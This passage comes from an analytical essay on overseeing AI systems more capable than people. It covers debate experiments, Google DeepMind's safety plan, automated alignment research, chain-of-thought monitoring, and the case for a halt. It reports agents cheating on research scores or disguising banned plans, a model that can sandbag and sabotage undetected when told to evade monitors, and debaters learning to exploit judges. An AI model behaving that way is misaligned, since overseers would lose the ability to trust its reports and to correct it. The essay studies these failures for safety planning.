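| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

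Debate looks best in the table, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Working in stages doesn't remove the problem, because every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time.

These percentages come from lines fitted to games between AI models that were only role-playing deception, so they don't predict how well people would oversee a superintelligence. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, attackers improved faster than defenders, mainly because they got better at planting flaws that worked, not at hiding them. How quickly oversight fails therefore depends on the task as well as on the capability gap between the overseer and the AI.

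### What happened with human judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. With a single adviser assigned to one side, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

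The rise is statistically significant, but the study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the debates. With so few judges, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from chance, as is the final nine-point lead over the group with an adviser. The debate group also started below 50 percent, so if some of its first answers were unlucky guesses, its accuracy would probably have risen a little even without a debate.

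Carro and colleagues got a larger gain by combining people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

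*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could win with rhetorical tricks. Each of 369 people read and judged an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or repeated early impressions to influence the judge. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

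Only 30 percent of participants could say which side had used a trick. Of those who could, 48 percent chose that side, compared with 63 percent of everyone else. This suggests that an opponent who pointed out the trick might reduce its effect, but the opponents had no chance to do so because the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left the replies unchanged. They had also kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Both choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in a live debate, although an AI trained to win might find better tricks than the four they tested.

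Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier.

### Where the analogy with interactive proofs fails

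The question "Is this plan good for people?" is imprecise, unlike the question of whether two graphs are the same. If an AI proposed a dam, people could test its claims about cost and flooding, but they might disagree about whether cheaper power for a million households justifies moving 2,000 villagers.

Making a question precise enough to check can change its meaning. For instance, a checker could confirm that a plan raises a group's total income even though it leaves most of the group worse off. If one person gains £100 and nine others lose £10 each, the total still rises by £10. Even mathematicians, who work with precise questions, had to check whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper matched its Lean code.

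An answer can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI doing social science research that searches hundreds of subgroups for a surprising result. If a job-training scheme has no effect and the AI tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will appear to benefit by chance. The AI could report one of them with correct figures, and a checker who tested each sentence separately would find nothing wrong. In a debate, a rival AI could point out the other 99 tests, which is a good reason to prefer debate to sentence-by-sentence checking for questions like this.

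But debate then depends on the judge, and people are easier to influence than a program that compares graphs. In the persuasion experiments with elite debaters, accurate claims were no more persuasive than false ones. Training could make this worse, because a debater rewarded for the judge's approval will learn whatever wins it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

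Repetition fixes the problem with the graphs, but it can't be relied on to do so with judges. If 101 judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the same trick works on all of them and lowers each judge's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding more judges will lower that figure further.

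Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to objections. In their study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others, but they may just have been more careful readers. Giving the checklist to a random half of the judges, in debates where the opponent can respond to misleading arguments, would show whether it helps.

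## What follows for planning how to align AI?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. This would be much easier if AI stopped improving at the human level, because people could then review its work as they review each other's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which starts from the assumption that there is "no human ceiling" on AI. They support it with three claims:

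1. AI has already passed the best humans at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so the list of such tasks should get longer.
3. No principled argument shows that AI will stop improving once it matches the most capable people.

Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal", because it is mainly that they looked for such an argument and didn't find one. McGinn and Chollet do argue for a maximum not far above us, but McGinn's figure is a guess and Chollet's limit doesn't apply to speed and memory. Shah and colleagues note that running human-level AI at much greater scale and speed could produce results beyond anything people achieve, so their assumption could hold for practical purposes even if Chollet is right. They also only need to treat superhuman AI as a serious possibility,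 which requires much less evidence than predicting it.

### What Google DeepMind concludes from this

Because AI may become more capable than the people overseeing it, Shah and colleagues make scalable oversight, which they call amplified oversight, a central part of their plan. They want a person's feedback to be as good as it would be if that person understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, if an AI wrote a legal contract several thousand pages long, a lawyer might have to judge only the few lines that a second AI had criticised.

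They also expect AI systems to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work over several generations of AI systems. Human researchers and many copies of the current system look for ways to align its successor. They then estimate the chance that the successor is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps align the next system. The process has to begin with a system that isn't scheming, and each step has to be small enough for the existing system to manage.

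Shah and colleagues also rely on small steps. They assume that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power and research, although a lot of progress might still happen within a short time. They treat automated research as a way to speed up safety work, not as its main aim, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. Their plan therefore covers the next few steps, and they don't claim it would work for an arbitrarily capable mind.

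The plan's second line of defence is to treat the AI like an employee who might be disloyal. Developers would limit what it can access, record what it does and have other systems watch for suspicious behaviour.

### Three cases to plan for

How well these measures work depends on what people can do with the AI's output. The table covers three cases. Interpretability means studying a model's internal workings, and eliciting what a model knows means getting it to reveal information that its overseers can't check.

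| Measure | People can understand the work | People can check it but not understand it | People can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Works, given enough time | Works for results people can test | Shows only what persuades the reviewer |
| AI-assisted review | Saves time | Essential | Only as good as the AI that assists |
| Interpretability | A useful extra | Could expose false explanations | Badly needed, but unproven |
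| Eliciting what a model knows | Rarely needed | People can test it on known answers | Badly needed, but unproven |
| Delegating alignment research | Fairly safe, with audits | Fairly safe where success is measurable | Dangerous |
| Slowing or stopping | Gives reviewers time | Gives time to build better checks | Works, if every developer complies |

One system can fall in all three columns. It might write an email that anyone can follow, a proof that only Lean can check and a political strategy that nobody can evaluate. Planners therefore have to decide which column each task belongs in, and reassess this for each new model.

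### If people can understand the work

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that trained people will keep up with AI at most tasks, which would put most of AI's work in this case. If they are right, companies could manage AI much as they manage staff, with audits, limited access and a second person's approval for risky actions. AI could still do serious harm, as dishonest employees sometimes do, but investigators could work out what had happened and developers could prevent it from happening again.

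The main difficulty would be the volume of AI output. If an AI writes 10,000 reports a day and people have time to read 300, they will soon notice a fault that affects one report in a hundred, but they will probably miss one that affects a single report. Another AI could read all 10,000 and pass on the most suspicious, and people could understand everything it passed on.

Developers already use AI in this way. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models before late 2025 to monitor other models' reasoning and spot attempted misuse. The article places these uses at the first of four levels of automation, where people still write the overall procedure and AI carries out some of the tasks.

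The measures for this case require few resources and are worth having anyway. But relying on them alone looks unwise now that AI has out-argued champion debaters and proved theorems that mathematicians can't explain.

### If people can check the work but not understand it

In this case, people can safely use AI's help with alignment wherever they have a good test of the results. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In normal science, they check whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think the question through, as philosophers do. One such question is whether a system that behaves well while it is weak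 would still do so if it could take power.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds and less so about the third, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. He hopes AI can first do a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

He proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research. So if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build the MVP, and it would then do the remaining research much faster. The MVP might also succeed where people alone would fail. But this argument doesn't show that people will solve the problem, with or without an MVP.

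Companies may solve some of this problem anyway, because automating other research also requires them to evaluate work they can't easily judge. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that this helps enough. The reader argues that developers can ultimately measure an AI's abilities by its revenue, but have to judge its alignment by fallible human opinion. They also may not recover from a failure of alignment, as they can from a failed attempt to make AI more capable.

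### A test of automated alignment researchers

The best evidence for delegating measurable research to AI comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked AI agents to fix ten known problems in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around safety training. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results.

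Each problem had three to five tests, and a method had to improve results on all of them to score above zero. The agents never saw the questions, and the researchers kept another test entirely secret. The leading method did better than the untrained model on the secret test for all ten problems. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

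Chen and colleagues also tried one step of the plan in which each system helps align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent in a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the early version was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had already had some training related to alignment.

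The researchers' monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. A few tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Success on these ten problems is weak evidence about how agents would do on problems that have no test. It also depended on quick feedback. An agent that needs half an hour per experiment can run up to 96 in two days, but if a failure appears only after two days of work, the agent can check for it only once in that time.

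### When a check gets weaker

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this safeguard valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

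OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. But Astra did better in other tests of whether it stays within its authorised limits, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

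This evidence shows that a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, but not that Astra has thoughts too deep for people to understand. In either case, a planner who relied on reading that reasoning would have lost some protection. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought.

Some experts worry more about Astra's design. It uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that these experts expect other companies to copy the technique and extend it until people can't read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Developers partly control how much people can follow, and they could give up some performance to keep their models readable.

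### If people can neither understand nor check the work

When people can't check a piece of research, their approval shows only that it convinced them. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that in that case automated research could lead developers to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to interpret indirect evidence. If they use human approval to train AIs to do research, the training will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AIs can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

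Combining many studies can mislead people even if each study is sound. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a chance of about 0.02 percent. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 11 percent. AIs doing research are especially likely to share such assumptions if they had the same training.

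Scientists usually correct errors of judgement by trying again. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory counted against it. But if people wrongly believe that an AI is safe, they might not find out until it has done irreversible harm.

Scalable oversight may not be enough in this case. Most versions need the AI to explain its reasons in words, and Shah and colleagues accept that some reasons, such as patterns learned from vast amounts of data, may be hard to express that way. AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts are a harmless example.

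### Getting a model to tell us what it knows

People could do without the AI's reasons if they could get its honest conclusion. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting that conclusion "eliciting latent knowledge."

Suppose an AI designs a drug and predicts that it will damage the liver after 20 years. Its developers trained it to answer safety questions by rewarding answers that agree with their own tests, which last two years. When the tests would detect a drug's harm, an AI that reports its real prediction and an AI that predicts what the testers will conclude both get full reward. Their answers differ only about harm that the tests can't detect. People need the truth in those cases, but the training doesn't favour the AI that gives it.

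Researchers have tried to get around this by looking inside the model for a signal of truth. One method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so the signal should be high for one and low for the other. But other signals also fit this pattern, such as whether an optimist would agree with the statement. An optimist would agree with "the drug is safe" and disagree with "the drug is not safe", whether or not the drug is safe. Shah and colleagues cite work showing that arbitrary features can pass the test, and that in practice the method picks out whatever distinction is most prominent in the data.

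Another method is to train a detector on statements that people have labelled true or false. It works well on similar statements, but nobody knows whether it will work on questions too hard for people to label. Interpretability might eventually show which signal a model uses for its own beliefs, but Shah and colleagues say that the field isn't yet ready for such uses.

### A scientist without goals

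In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" with no goals in the world, so that people don't have to find out whether a very capable agent is trustworthy. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to speed up research or to help build safer superintelligence. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

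The AI that Bengio and colleagues propose could make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, to keep the predictions from becoming a way of influencing events. The researchers also argue that this AI would get safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and the added power should bring it closer to that solution.

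The guardrail is attractive because people could use it without following its reasoning. They would still need to know that its probabilities were right. They could check this for common events, since about ten of every thousand events it rates at 1 percent should happen. Checking a claimed one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would take millions of cases, and people would have to let some catastrophes occur. So they would have to trust that accuracy on ordinary events carries over to extremely rare ones. Scientist AI is also a research plan, and the companies that lead the field are mostly building agents.

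### Slowing down or stopping

People don't need to understand an AI's thoughts to decide not to build it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think developers using anything like today's methods can't control what goals a superintelligence would end up with, and would get no second chance. Their argument applies whether or not people could comprehend the AI's thoughts, as long as nobody could confirm its goals before it became too powerful to stop.

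A halt would be hard to maintain. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict research on better methods as well as large training runs.

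Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, because even an alignment MVP would need time to work. But he doubts that countries will manage a long global pause, so he wants to use whatever shorter delay they can agree on to automate safety research. If neither people nor an alignment MVP could solve the problem, he thinks the options would be to never build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers first, perhaps through software emulations of their brains. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that the danger is real.

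### Why planners can't wait for an answer

If people wait for evidence from a machine that some truths are beyond human understanding, they will have to build that machine before they prepare for it.

For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favour fixing problems as they appear, because early rules can do more harm than good. They don't think this approach is acceptable when a single failure could seriously harm all of humanity. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and ruled this out by calculation. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues think AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030. That would leave little time to settle questions that philosophers have debated for decades.

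Planners may also have less time to react than they expect. If AI had made events move ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this comparison to argue that people can't leave every difficult decision to a future aligned superintelligence, because some will have to be made before it exists.

### Which mistakes cost more?

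If developers assume that AI has no human ceiling and turn out to be wrong, they will only have spent money on oversight methods they didn't strictly need, and many of those methods would still help them review large volumes of ordinary work. Assuming a ceiling that doesn't exist could leave them relying on reviewers who can't tell good work from bad. Google DeepMind's assumption that there is no ceiling is therefore a sensible basis for planning, even though the evidence for its third claim is thin.

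The comparison is harder for a halt, because an unnecessary halt could be very costly. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A two-year delay would then cost two million lives. If a loss of control would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would be worth that cost only if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than

2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.025 percentage points.

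This threshold is so low that almost anyone who takes the risk seriously will think a halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk. Bengio and colleagues reason similarly in calling for precaution against severe harms of unknown probability. But a badly designed halt could raise the risk, for example if careful companies stopped and careless ones continued, and an increase of 0.025 points would do as much harm as an equal reduction would do good. So the case for a halt depends mostly on whether governments could enforce it on everyone.

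If developers refuse research help from AI that they could have checked, they lose time. Accepting research that they only think they can check is worse, because they may then deploy a dangerous system, confident that it is safe.

Developers can test their checking in advance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and seeing whether reviewers, helped by another AI, catch them. They also suggest asking non-experts to judge work that experts can grade, to see which kinds of help bring their answers closest to the right ones. Neither test can measure how well reviewers would check research that no expert can grade. But if reviewers miss most of the errors in papers within experts' reach, developers should not trust them to check more difficult research.
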